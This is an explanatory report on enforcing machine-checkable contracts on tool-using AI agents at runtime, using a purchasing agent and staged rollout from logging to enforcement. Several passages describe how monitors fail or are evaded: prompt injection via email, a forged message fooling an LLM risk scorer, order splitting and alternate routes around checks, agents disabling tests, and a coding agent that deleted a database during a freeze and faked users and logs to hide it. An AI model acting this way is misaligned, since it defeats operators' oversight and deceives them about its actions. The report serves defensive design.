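# Introducing Runtime Constraints on Autonomous Agents in Stages, with Operator Override, Escalation and Renegotiation

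## Behavioural contracts and how software enforces them on an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can look up a supplier, send an email or place an order without anyone approving each step in advance. A behavioural contract is a written, machine-checkable statement of what the agent may do, under which conditions, and what follows a breach. Software can check the agent's actions while it runs and block, change or hold those that break the contract, which engineers call runtime enforcement. A rule that seems right when written may still block work that nobody meant to stop, so organisations have reason to introduce rules gradually. They also need operators, people with the authority to stop the agent, rule on its requests or grant exceptions.

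### A model in a loop

Engineers argued for years about what counts as an agent. In September 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that they had settled on defining it as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. Software outside the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. In Anthropic's example, an agent given the task of fixing failing tests runs them and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

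The model only produces requests, which ordinary software either carries out or doesn't. Runtime enforcement happens between the request and its execution.

### What a contract adds to a prompt or to training

Organisations commonly write their rules into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. The model receives these rules as text, like everything else it reads. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) state in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that text alone cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, a malicious email may redirect it, or it may favour the company that supplied it. They add that training a model to follow human intentions makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

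Simple arithmetic shows why penalties in training don't close the gap. In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents that use tools, Besanson (2026) considers a risky action that earns a gain G when it goes well and a penalty M when it breaks a rule, which happens with probability ε. On average the action yields (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 99, an agent that maximises its average reward will take the risk whenever the chance of a breach is below 1 in 100. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. Besanson claims only that such cases exist, and a language model is hardly a pure maximiser of one number. Still, for many rules about money and law, breaches are rare and ignoring the rule brings an immediate gain.

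A contract takes the rule out of the model's hands. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds one from four parts: preconditions for starting, invariants that must hold throughout, governance policies that limit actions, and recovery steps for when the agent strays. Software evaluates these against what the agent does, so the reason behind a bad request stops mattering. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is arranging a family's trip. It reads an email with a planted instruction to send a passport to an unknown address. The software that guards the passport has no means of spotting the trick. It only finds that the address is not the approved consulate, and refuses. (Their scheme is stricter than most, since the agent must attach a machine-checkable proof that each call keeps the contract.)

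Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 real agent failures in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Ng, Han and colleagues argue that a check outside the model should have blocked the deletion. The work is a position paper, and they judged for themselves which safeguard would have helped in each incident, so the survey is better evidence that such failures happen than of how many a contract would stop. Enforcement also doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong, because the software will reliably apply the wrong rule.

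### The purchasing agent

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company and handles 1,000 orders in an eight-hour day, about one every 29 seconds. Its contract requires a person to approve any order of €50,000 or more. If the purchasing manager doesn't answer within 600 seconds, the order is denied. The threshold, the time limit and the denial come from Besanson's published specification for a procurement agent, and the 1,000 orders come from the accompanying simulation. The eight-hour day is this report's assumption.

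In machine-checkable form, the rule applies if the requested tool is the one that creates purchase orders and the amount is at least 50,000. The request specifies both the tool and the amount, so the software can evaluate the rule without judgement or a second language model.

In Besanson's simulation the typical order was worth about €4,900, with a long tail of large ones. When the rules were applied only in an audit afterwards, an average of 26.8 large orders per 1,000 went through unapproved. With a check before execution, none did, because the simulation assumed that the check never erred. When Besanson made the check miss 10 per cent of the orders it should have caught, and enforcement fail a further 5 per cent of the time, 3.66 orders per 1,000 went through unapproved. If the purchasing agent's orders are of similar sizes, its managers will receive a request about every 18 minutes.

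### One order through the loop

Suppose the agent tries to buy machine parts for €62,000. The model proposes the purchase by producing a request that specifies the tool, the supplier and the amount, but nothing has been ordered yet.

Before execution, the software compares the request with the contract. The amount is over the threshold, so the software holds the order and notifies a manager. If the manager approves, the order moves on. If the manager refuses, the model receives the refusal and plans again. The manager may also change the order, in which case Besanson's algorithm repeats the whole check, since the edit can break another rule. Besanson's paper is inconsistent about what happens if the manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds. In the prose, the software denies the order, but in the pseudocode it ends the agent's entire run. At 1,000 orders a day the difference matters, because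 one manager's failure to respond could halt all purchasing. The purchasing agent follows the prose, so it drops the order and continues with the next.

Once the manager approves, the software sends the order to the purchasing system. A second check then looks at the result. It cannot call back an order that has just gone out, but it can slow or stop the next one, which suits rules about totals, such as the amount spent in the past 24 hours. (Which kinds of rule belong at which point is a matter for whoever writes the contract.)

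Finally, the software records the request, the state before and after, the rules it evaluated and their results, and the person or program responsible. Besanson wants the system to produce this record as it runs, so that an auditor can compare it with the contract without needing access to the model or anyone's recollections.

### Allow, review, deny

A check before execution returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or review, which sends the action to a person. Several rules can apply to the same request, so the contract also needs an order of precedence. In *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), the strictest verdict applies. If any matching rule denies the action, the verdict is deny. Otherwise, the verdict is review if a matching rule requires it, a required document is missing, or no rule matches. All other actions are allowed. For example, an €8,000 order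 from a verified supplier goes through without review. A €62,000 order goes to a manager, unless the supplier is on a sanctions list, in which case the software denies it without sending it to a manager. The sequence of the rules therefore doesn't affect the verdict, and nobody can loosen a prohibition by adding a permissive rule.

Checks can also crash, hang, or wait for a person who never replies. A check fails closed if the action is then blocked, and fails open if the action goes ahead. A default setting may determine which happens, so developers can overlook it. Anthropic lets developers attach their own checks to its agent. If such a check takes too long before a tool call, the software blocks the call, so the check fails closed. If the check crashes, it can fail open. Unless the developer has set it to block, the call moves on to the ordinary permission rules as though the check had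 raised no objection. The software does not treat a check as failing if it catches its own error and returns an empty answer.

Besanson insists on denying an action when no operator can answer in time, because failing open would remove human oversight exactly when the operators are busiest. But failing closed can make a valid €62,000 order miss its delivery date. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues soften this by sending unfamiliar actions to review instead of denying them under a blanket rule. If a review ends in denial after 600 seconds, though, its usefulness depends on the reviewer, and without one it only delays the denial.

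### Where the idea comes from, and what a monitor cannot enforce

The word "contract" comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992) compared the parts of a program to the parties to a business deal, such as a customer and a courier. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilos, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 6 kilos, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. Programmers can likewise specify what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees in return. Bhardwaj extends this scheme from single function calls to whole sessions with an agent, during which the agent's behaviour can drift.

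The enforcement mechanism comes from computer security, in particular the reference monitor, a component that stands between a program and whatever needs protection. The concept goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The monitor must intercept every access, be protected from tampering by the program, and be small enough for people to verify. The first requirement is easy to fail. Anthropic's documentation includes a check that stops the agent from changing a file of secrets with its two file-editing tools, but the check never runs if the agent writes to the same file through a general command line. The purchasing agent would have the same gap if it could email suppliers who accept orders by email. Such gaps matter in practice because a model that receives a refusal typically tries another approach.

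In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that even a flawless monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop it. Safety properties are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Any breach of such a rule occurs at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has and then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it just before the breach. But a monitor can never establish a breach of the rule that a customer who has paid must receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller's program might still deliver at the next step, and stopping the program would only prevent it from doing so.

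A deadline in seconds raises a different problem. It is a safety property, since the breach happens when time runs out, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The purchasing contract involves both. Software can guarantee that no order of €50,000 or more goes out without approval, but not that a manager answers within 600 seconds. It can deny the order if no answer has arrived by then, so the rule it enforces applies to the order rather than to the manager.

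### Why enforcement comes in stages

It follows from Schneider's result that an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a contract that blocked all 1,000 orders would have a perfect compliance record. A count of prevented breaches is therefore no evidence that the rules are good, and evaluating them also requires counting the legitimate work they stopped.

That number can be large even for careful rules. VeriWeave Govern let through nothing it should have stopped in 60,000 synthetic test cases. But on a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, which two people judged independently, it sent 30 to review unnecessarily. The same share of the purchasing agent's orders would mean 200 needless reviews a day, one every two and a half minutes. The agent's actual share may be different, since a threshold on an amount is a far simpler rule than a regulation.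 A company that doesn't test the rule before switching it on will find out the true share from its suppliers, once real orders are held up.

At the rate in Besanson's simulation, a company that tests the approval rule for 20 working days before enforcing it lets about 540 large orders through, unless people approve them some other way. The usual compromise is to start with a shadow stage, in which the checks compute their decisions on real orders without blocking any, and to begin blocking once those decisions have proved sound.

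## Writing rules that can be checked while the agent runs

Before a company can try out its approval rule on real orders, it has to write the rule in a form that software can evaluate. "Large purchases need a manager's approval" doesn't specify how large, or which manager. The company can fix this by writing "€50,000 or more" and listing the managers. Many other sentences in a purchasing policy are hard to make this precise, and some of them should stay out of the contract.

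### Which rules suit runtime enforcement

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes that a rule is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if it passes four tests: software can observe the event before it happens, the rule gives a definite answer, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The approval rule passes all four. The request contains the amount, comparing two numbers takes no judgement, a €62,000 order can usually wait ten minutes, and once the order is out the company may owe the money.

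Koch's worked example is also a procurement agent. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders scores high on the tests. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be fair and contestable scores low, because nobody can reduce "fair" to a comparison that software makes before each order. Koch leaves that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Credentials can largely enforce a rule that the agent may use only the systems it needs, since an agent without access to payroll hardly needs a check on payroll. Koch argues for the tests but did not measure whether two teams would sort the same policy the same way.

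*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a mathematical counterpart to the demand for an observable event and a definite answer. It considers a check that decides before each action and must never block an agent that is following the policy. Such a check can enforce a policy only if it is a safety property and the check can tell, from the actions so far, whether the next one would break it. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient qualifies, because software can keep a running total per recipient and day. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is also a safety property, but a classifier has to judge what counts as personal data and will sometimes be wrong. The company then has to balance missed breaches against false blocks, which are permitted actions that the check stops.

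This kind of check cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment, because the confirmation hasn't happened yet when the agent proposes the payment. Blocking the payment would stop legitimate work, and allowing it doesn't ensure the confirmation follows. Similarly, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that refusing a booking agent's request can prevent a wrong action but cannot force the right one. Often the contract's author can rewrite the rule as a prohibition, such as "No new payment to a supplier whose last payment is unconfirmed." This version is a safety property and achieves much of the original rule's purpose.

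### Hard, soft and escalation constraints

The agent may never break a hard constraint, so the software blocks any action that would. The agent may break a soft constraint if it returns to compliance within a set number of steps. An escalation constraint requires an operator to decide. The purchasing agent needs a hard constraint against orders to unverified or sanctioned suppliers, a soft constraint on total spending over 24 hours, and an escalation constraint that requires a manager's approval for orders of €50,000 or more.

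Besanson labels the approval rule "hard" in the simulation and "escalation" in the sample specification. In Besanson's algorithm, a breach of a hard constraint ends the agent's run, while an escalation holds the order and refers it to a person. Escalation fits the approval rule better, because the company allows a €62,000 order as long as it is approved before it goes out.

Soft constraints are easy to set badly. Besanson's example caps spending at €500,000 in any 24 hours and starts to slow the agent at €475,000. The simulated orders average about €10,100, because a few very large ones pull the mean far above the typical €4,900. An agent placing such orders reaches the threshold after about 47 of them. In the simulation, around 940 of 1,000 orders went over the threshold under the schemes that didn't slow the agent down.

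Slowing the agent cut the number to 99, but the pauses in the sample specification would help much less with the purchasing agent. They get longer as the overspend grows, up to a maximum of about 148 seconds. Even with a pause of that length before every order, the agent could place about 195 orders in an eight-hour day, worth nearly €2 million. A soft constraint is useful only if the response can bring the agent back within the limit. The limit here is also wrong for a company that spends €10 million a day.

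### Where the check goes

Whoever writes a contract has to choose when each check runs. It is normally best to run a check as soon as the software has the information it needs, because a check that runs after an order can only affect the next one.

| Constraint | When the check runs | Response | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Before the action, or during it if it unfolds in stages | Block | Unverified or sanctioned supplier |
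| Soft | During or after the action | Log, slow down or correct | Spending over 24 hours |
| Escalation | Before the action, or after it if only the result reveals the problem | Hold and ask an operator | Order of €50,000 or more |

Whoever writes a rule must also choose where to put the check. Besanson ranks four layers from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the orchestration code that runs the agent's loop, the tool itself, and a policy layer outside the agent's process, such as a network gateway. A hard constraint must never exist only in the prompt. A check in the orchestration code works until the agent finds another route, such as ordering from a supplier by email. A purchasing system that itself refuses unapproved orders blocks more routes, but it can't stop that email either, so the company must also restrict what the agent may send.

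Stating the €50,000 threshold in the prompt is still useful because the model will then make fewer requests that the software refuses, which saves managers' time and computing time. Besanson treats this as a gain in efficiency, not enforcement.

A second language model is a poor judge of hard constraints, partly because the same deceptive input can mislead both models. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research deployment in which a model scored each tool call for risk, and software held any call that scored 3 or more out of 10 until a person decided. When the researchers inserted a forged user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored below the threshold.

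### The €50,000 rule as a full record

Besanson derives the approval rule from article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The article mentions neither €50,000 nor 600 seconds. The company chooses both, with its lawyers and whoever runs purchasing, and this choice is the part of the translation that no software can check. (Purchasing isn't among the high-risk categories that Besanson lists, so the article serves as an illustration. An ordinary company policy would do as well.)

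After that choice, most of the work is filling in fields. The record below adapts Besanson's published one to the purchasing agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R01, never reused for another rule |
| Source | Company purchasing policy |
| Class | Escalation |
| Condition | The tool creates a purchase order and the amount is at least €50,000 |
| Operating point | Exactly €50,000, with no tolerance for missed orders |
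| Verification | Before execution, within 5 milliseconds |
| Response | Hold the order and notify the purchasing managers |
| No answer | Deny after 600 seconds |
| Log entry | Who the agent acts for, which agent acted, the tool, the authority it used, the rule and the manager's decision |
| Owner | Head of purchasing |

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends the stable identifier. If nobody ever renumbers a rule, old logs and tests still point to the right one after the contract changes. The owner field comes from Koch, who wants every control to have an accountable person. The operating point is the value at which the check fires. It would be the most contested field in the record for a classifier that scores emails for personal data, though it looks redundant here.

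The record makes gaps easier to find. Its condition checks each order separately, so an agent that splits a €62,000 purchase into two orders of €31,000 never triggers it. A model that has just been refused might well try this. A second rule that limits the running total per supplier per day, like the transfer cap in Ray's example, closes the gap.

Rules that depend on earlier events are common. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agent policies through the operating system, translated 607 policies, of which 28 per cent depended on an earlier event and 214 (35 per cent) needed an exception. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed call against the whole history of the run. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. It can check only tool calls, so it misses whatever happens inside an opaque script.

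Missing data causes another kind of gap. The supplier rule requires that the sanctions list contain no match. If the sanctions database is down, the lookup also returns no match, and careless code will treat the supplier as clean. Song therefore distinguishes a successful search that found nothing from a failed lookup and from an outdated result. Even a successful search proves little if the list is incomplete, so the contract has to specify which sources the company trusts when they return no match.

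### Translating a whole policy

A company with hundreds of policy sentences can cheaply have a language model write the records, but the results need checking. *ActPlane* puts the cost at under 3 US cents per policy, against roughly $11 for an engineer. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the extracted access rules matched the correct ones exactly for only about 44 per cent of 714 sentences. Forcing the model to produce well-formed rules left that figure almost unchanged. A government reference system accepted every rule, right or wrong. It also had no way to check conditions, so 98 of 715 permissions applied all the time when they should have applied only in certain circumstances.

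In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into checks on tool calls. Of the extracted rules, 37 per cent for the airline and 13 per cent for the retailer had structural defects. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. Yu and colleagues found the defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which does not require a language model.

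With the surviving rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retail agent. The airline agent also made only a third as many state-changing calls, but its success rate rose, so it did not necessarily do less useful work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests that the success rate rose because the rules blocked wrong changes to the database, which can make a task impossible to finish.

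A rule can pass every structural check and still not do what the policy intended. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an airline's policy listed several alternative grounds for cancelling a booking, but the translation made one of them a condition for every cancellation. Seven of the eight failed trials were on a single task, where this mistake was decisive. The purchasing agent would have a similar problem if "a framework contract or two quotes" became "a framework contract and two quotes". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly verify that a formal rule agrees with its prose original, because the prose is ambiguous. People can, however, compare the rule's verdicts on specific orders with their own.

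A system also needs a way to handle policy sentences that it can't translate into checkable rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant whose policy is to close any window that is more than 20 per cent open when the air conditioning comes on. The software reads each window's position, compares it with 20 and prepares a call to close the window. If it can't validate the call's arguments, it downgrades the rule to advice. This is sensible for windows, but in purchasing, a hard constraint that was downgraded to advice without notice would be worse than no constraint, because the managers would believe that it was in force.

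### How reliably an agent keeps a contract

Perfect compliance is unrealistic for rules about how the agent behaves over a long session, such as staying within a budget or keeping a professional tone. Bhardwaj allows for this in the contract, which is a tuple, C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R). P contains the preconditions, I the invariants that the state must satisfy at every step, and G the governance policies that each action must satisfy. R, the recovery mechanism, covers only soft constraints and assigns a short sequence of corrective actions to a broken one. If R has no remedy, the software reports a failed recovery and leaves the matter to a person or a supervising program.

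Bhardwaj then defines what it means to keep such a contract most of the time. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if two conditions hold, given that the preconditions were true at the start:

- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it keeps drops below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

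Suppose a contract has ten soft constraints, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent breaks two of them at once, it has three steps to get back to one. But it may break one of the ten for the entire session and still satisfy the definition, so a soft constraint that matters on its own needs its own target. (Bhardwaj also defines a score for gradual drift, which is a tool for monitoring.)

In theory, recovery makes a large difference. Suppose the agent complies at each step with probability q, and recovery repairs a breach in time with probability r. Without recovery, the chance that a session of T steps has no breach is q^T, which is 36.6 per cent when q = 0.99 and T = 100. With recovery, the chance of an unrepaired breach at each step is (1 − q)(1 − r), so the chance that the agent repairs every breach is at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r). If r = 0.95, this lower bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05,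 or 95 per cent.

Bhardwaj assumes that steps are independent, which is doubtful for a language model because a model that has misread the policy at one step will probably misread it at the next. If breaches cluster this way, the share of sessions without one could be far above 36.6 per cent. With other patterns, it could be lower. The 95 per cent bound doesn't need this assumption, because it adds up the chances of failure at each step, and that sum is an upper limit on the chance of any failure whether or not the steps are independent. The bound still depends on the two rates being right. In Bhardwaj's own tests on seven models, recovery succeeded between 17 and 100 per cent of the time. With a recovery rate of 17 per cent, the bound for the same session also falls to 17 per cent.

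The bound also weakens as sessions get longer. If each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily orders counts as a step, the same rates guarantee only a 50 per cent chance that the agent repairs every breach. Recovery would have to succeed 99.5 per cent of the time to restore the 95 per cent guarantee.

Repairing breaches is not enough for a hard constraint. The 36.6 per cent is the share of sessions without a breach, and the 95 per cent is the share in which the agent repaired whatever it broke. The agent breaks the rules equally often in both cases, about once every 100 steps. That may be fine for a budget, but an order to a sanctioned supplier is a breach as soon as it is sent, even if the agent cancels it a minute later. Again assuming independence, a 99 per cent chance of a day without any such breach would require the agent and its checks together to let through no more than about one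 prohibited order per 100,000 orders. A model is unlikely to achieve that rate on its own, so hard constraints need a check that blocks prohibited actions.

### When several checks apply

A single order can trigger several records at once. VeriWeave Govern then puts deny before review and review before allow. It sends unknown actions and cases with missing evidence to review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the parts of this rule by removing them one at a time and rerunning their synthetic cases. They counted false allows, which are actions the check let through but should have blocked or sent to review. The complete system had none. False allows made up 21 per cent of all cases without precedence for denials, 13 per cent without review for unknown actions, and 29 per cent without the check on evidence. The cases deliberately included conflicting rules and missing documents, so a company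 with simpler orders should expect smaller effects.

The evidence check tests whether each required type of document is present. If a rule requires an approved change record, other documents can't replace it, however many there are, and an agent can't get an order through by withholding a required document. It might still gain by withholding a document that contradicts another, since the software can detect a contradiction only if it has both. The purchasing agent's software should therefore fetch supplier records itself instead of relying on what the agent submits.

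### Every gate, or a weighted score

A popular alternative is to add up risk signals and block an action when the total is too high. Suppose the company gives a weight of 0.45 to a large amount, 0.30 to a new supplier and 0.25 to a sanctions match, and blocks orders that score 0.6 or more. A small order to a familiar supplier on the sanctions list scores 0.25 and goes through, because a sanctions match isn't enough to block an order by itself.

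Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract uses gates, which are checks that must all pass before the agent may act. At a minimum, they check that the action is within its permitted bounds, the context is fresh, the evidence is complete, the component is eligible for the task, a qualified reviewer is available where one is needed, and no earlier failure remains unresolved. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and anything except a pass blocks the action. Scores may help decide which cases to look at first, but they can't authorise an action.

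Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half were harmless controls. Of the others, 63 should have been blocked and 24 should have gone to a person. The score used the weights and threshold from the sanctions example above, which come from a vendor's documentation. It admitted 56 of the 63 cases that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a person. The gates admitted none of the 63 and, at first, 7 of the 24. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors on those same cases until none of the 24 got through.

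The score did worse than the gates mainly because of the vendor's settings. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, it made the same decision as the gates in every case, including the same two false blocks. Zabolotnii proves that if each signal is either on or off, and each appears alone in at least one case, the two methods agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single signal is then enough to block the action. If the threshold is higher than some weight, a case with only that signal gets through. A score therefore matches the gates only when its settings prevent a good sign from offsetting a bad one, and the relative sizes of the weights then have no effect on the decision. Gates are a simpler way to write the same rule, and nobody can loosen them by adjusting a weight.

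Both methods depend on the detectors that feed them. For a second test, Zabolotnii had a model from another company write 124 new cases from the policy and a public description of the gates, without access to the gates themselves. The gates and the tuned score both admitted 35 of the 79 harmful cases. Some of these were faults in the test setup, obvious dummy passwords or matters that the gates were never meant to cover. After correcting for these, 16 of 62 remained, about a quarter, including real credentials hidden in connection addresses and tests that the agent had switched off in ways the detectors didn't recognise. Zabolotnii made this selection with an AI coding assistant, and the cases are synthetic, so the exact share means little for other systems. But the reason for the failures applies to other systems too, because no method of combining checks can use a signal that nobody has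 built. For example, the purchasing agent's gates will all admit two orders of €31,000 to the same supplier until someone writes a rule that adds up orders per supplier.

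## Introducing enforcement in stages

A company can discover missing rules, such as a limit on the daily total per supplier, by running its contract on real orders and studying the decisions it disagrees with. If the contract could block orders during this trial, it would hold up legitimate purchases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore recommend moving from observe to shadow, then to selective enforcement and finally to broad enforcement. They tested their software on constructed cases and don't report taking a company through the stages, so the sequence is based on engineering judgement.

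### From observing to blocking

In the observe stage, the software translates each action into a common form and logs it but blocks nothing, so the agent can still do as much harm as before. VeriWeave Govern's form records who acts, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time. An order placed through the purchasing system and one sent by email then look alike in the log. People read the log to learn what the agent does, which may involve tools and suppliers that nobody considered when writing the contract.

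The log must also contain every value that later rules will test. Bhardwaj found about six breaches of soft constraints per session when agents ran under a contract, but only about 0.1 when sessions recorded without a contract were replayed through the same software. If contracts simply reveal breaches that were already there, as Bhardwaj concludes, the replay should have revealed them too. The recordings may have lacked values such as a score for tone, or the contract's text in the prompt may have changed how the agents behaved, and either problem makes old logs a poor substitute for a shadow stage.

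In the shadow stage, the software also computes verdicts without enforcing them, and reviewers look at every case where a verdict differs from the company's existing practice. If the software would have stopped an order the purchasing staff consider normal, the rule is too strict or lacks an exception. If the software would have allowed an order the staff would have refused, a rule is missing.

The reviewers should not be the people who wrote the rules. In the test on 150 regulatory cases, VeriWeave Govern sent 30 to review unnecessarily. The developers had first labelled the cases themselves, and they had also marked 30 cases for review that both independent judges would have allowed. Comparing the system's decisions with the developers' labels would therefore have hidden the problem.

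The agent can do as much harm in the shadow stage as in the observe stage, but the company now has a written record of breaches it didn't stop. Someone needs to be responsible for acting on serious breaches the same day, for example by cancelling the order.

During selective enforcement, the software enforces narrow rules for types of action that the company understands well, and ambiguous types go to a person. The purchasing agent might buy office supplies without review while machine parts still need a signature. The company now learns how the agent reacts to a refusal. The software can stop legitimate orders for the first time, and the agent may switch to actions that no active rule covers. (The number of reviews can also jump, which is a matter of having enough people to answer them.)

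Broad enforcement extends the rules to the remaining types of action. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would take this step only once the company understands the review load, its handling of incidents and the decision diff, which lists the recorded cases where two versions of the contract give different results. Mistakes in the rules now affect all of the agent's work, and harm that no rule covers is still possible. The log should keep the same format throughout, so an auditor can trace a decision to enforce back to the shadow data behind it.

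*Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a safer kind of "shadow mode" in commercial contracts, in which the agent itself runs in parallel and doesn't influence live decisions until the customer has validated it. The purchasing agent would only propose orders, and staff would place them. A bad proposal does no harm unless someone acts on it, but the company saves no work until the stage ends.

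### Adding kinds of rule, or learning what is normal

Besanson proposes a ladder of levels that add new kinds of rules instead of enforcing the same rules more strictly. At Level 1, the system enforces only hard constraints, checks each action beforehand and logs everything the agent does. Level 2 adds soft constraints and a check after each action. Level 3 adds checks during the action, escalation constraints and a system that passes decisions to operators. Level 4 covers several agents that delegate work to one another. The ladder has no shadow stage, so each rule takes full effect as soon as its level is introduced. Besanson lists a shadow rollout on a real agent as future work.

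A company that followed this ladder would sensibly block orders to sanctioned suppliers from the start. But the approval rule for orders of €50,000 or more is an escalation constraint, so it would take effect only at level 3, and until then the company would need another way to approve large orders. The sequence of levels helps with soft constraints, because the company can use data from the level 1 log to set them. After one day of logging, it would see that the €500,000 spending cap is far too low for the purchasing agent.

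Optimizely, which sells marketing software, uses another sequence for its customers' agents. *Beyond evals* (Bokil, 2026) describes four modes. In learn mode, the software records successful runs, including which tools the agent called, how often, in what order and for how long. In observe mode, it flags runs that deviate from this pattern, and in enforce mode it stops them. In rescue mode, it pauses the run and tells the agent how to correct course, for example by stopping its search and writing the email. If a rescue isn't possible, a fixed limit ends the run.

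Rescue comes last even though it is gentler than stopping, perhaps because the software has to work out what the agent should do instead. Bokil doesn't report how often the flags or the rescues are wrong.

This kind of software can catch an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it can't replace a written rule, because normal behavior may not be permitted. If the purchasing agent split every large order during learn mode, splitting would become part of the normal pattern, and a single order for €62,000 would look suspicious.

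### What happened with older security systems

Administrators have introduced security rules gradually for decades. SELinux, which controls what programs on a Linux computer may access, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden accesses without preventing them. An administrator can apply this mode to one type of program while still enforcing the rules for the rest. Gatekeeper, which checks changes to clusters of servers managed by Kubernetes, has three settings: "dryrun" records a violation, "warn" allows the change but warns whoever requested it, and "deny" rejects the change.

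Unlike a log entry, a warning becomes part of the text that the model reads. The model may then correct itself, which is useful, but the company no longer sees how the agent behaves without the rule.

Websites can use a Content Security Policy to list the sources from which a browser may load scripts and other content. In report-only mode, the browser reports violations but still loads the content. According to Report URI's *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years*, the British government's website switched to enforcement in 2023, moving about 15 applications one at a time.

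The email standard DMARC shows how a staged rollout can stall. The owner of an internet domain publishes a policy asking receiving servers to do one of three things with messages that fail authentication: take no action ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). Owners are meant to start with "none", read the reports that receivers send back, and then tighten the policy.

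Many domain owners never tighten a monitor-only DMARC policy. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) counted 398,597 sites with a DMARC record, 51.4 per cent of them in monitor-only mode. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that 46.9 per cent of 458,467 domains with a record fully enforced it, down 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The figures in EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) imply that 56 per cent of domains with a valid record used "none", the monitor-only setting.

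Berezin partly blames a 2024 Google and Yahoo requirement that bulk senders publish a DMARC record. A policy of "none" met the requirement, and many domains stopped there. The most common record, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, includes no address for reports, so the owners of those domains receive no data that could justify a stricter policy. A company that requires every agent to "have a contract" could likewise end up with many contracts that enforce nothing.

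Deployments don't always stall before enforcement. More than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies enforce DMARC, according to EasyDMARC, probably because they have staff to read the reports. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) counted 170,057 sites with an enforcing Content Security Policy and only 9,979 with a report-only one. That comparison overstates the websites' success, since an enforcing policy can be too loose to block much and the count omits sites that tried report-only mode and gave up. To avoid stalling, a shadow stage should begin with a named owner and a date for deciding whether to enforce.

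### Log-only modes for agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a log-only mode for agents. Its AgentCore service checks an agent's tool calls against a company's rules at a gateway outside the agent's code. These rules became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service evaluates a log-only rule on every request but ignores the result when deciding whether to allow the request, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. It also counts how often the rule would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero, activating the rule would not block the agent's current traffic.

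A new rule is active unless the developer chooses log-only, so a developer who forgets the setting skips the shadow stage. Bhardwaj's software has the opposite default for soft constraints. When the agent breaks one, the software only sends a notification until a developer adds a recovery step, so a company that overlooks this stays in the monitoring stage.

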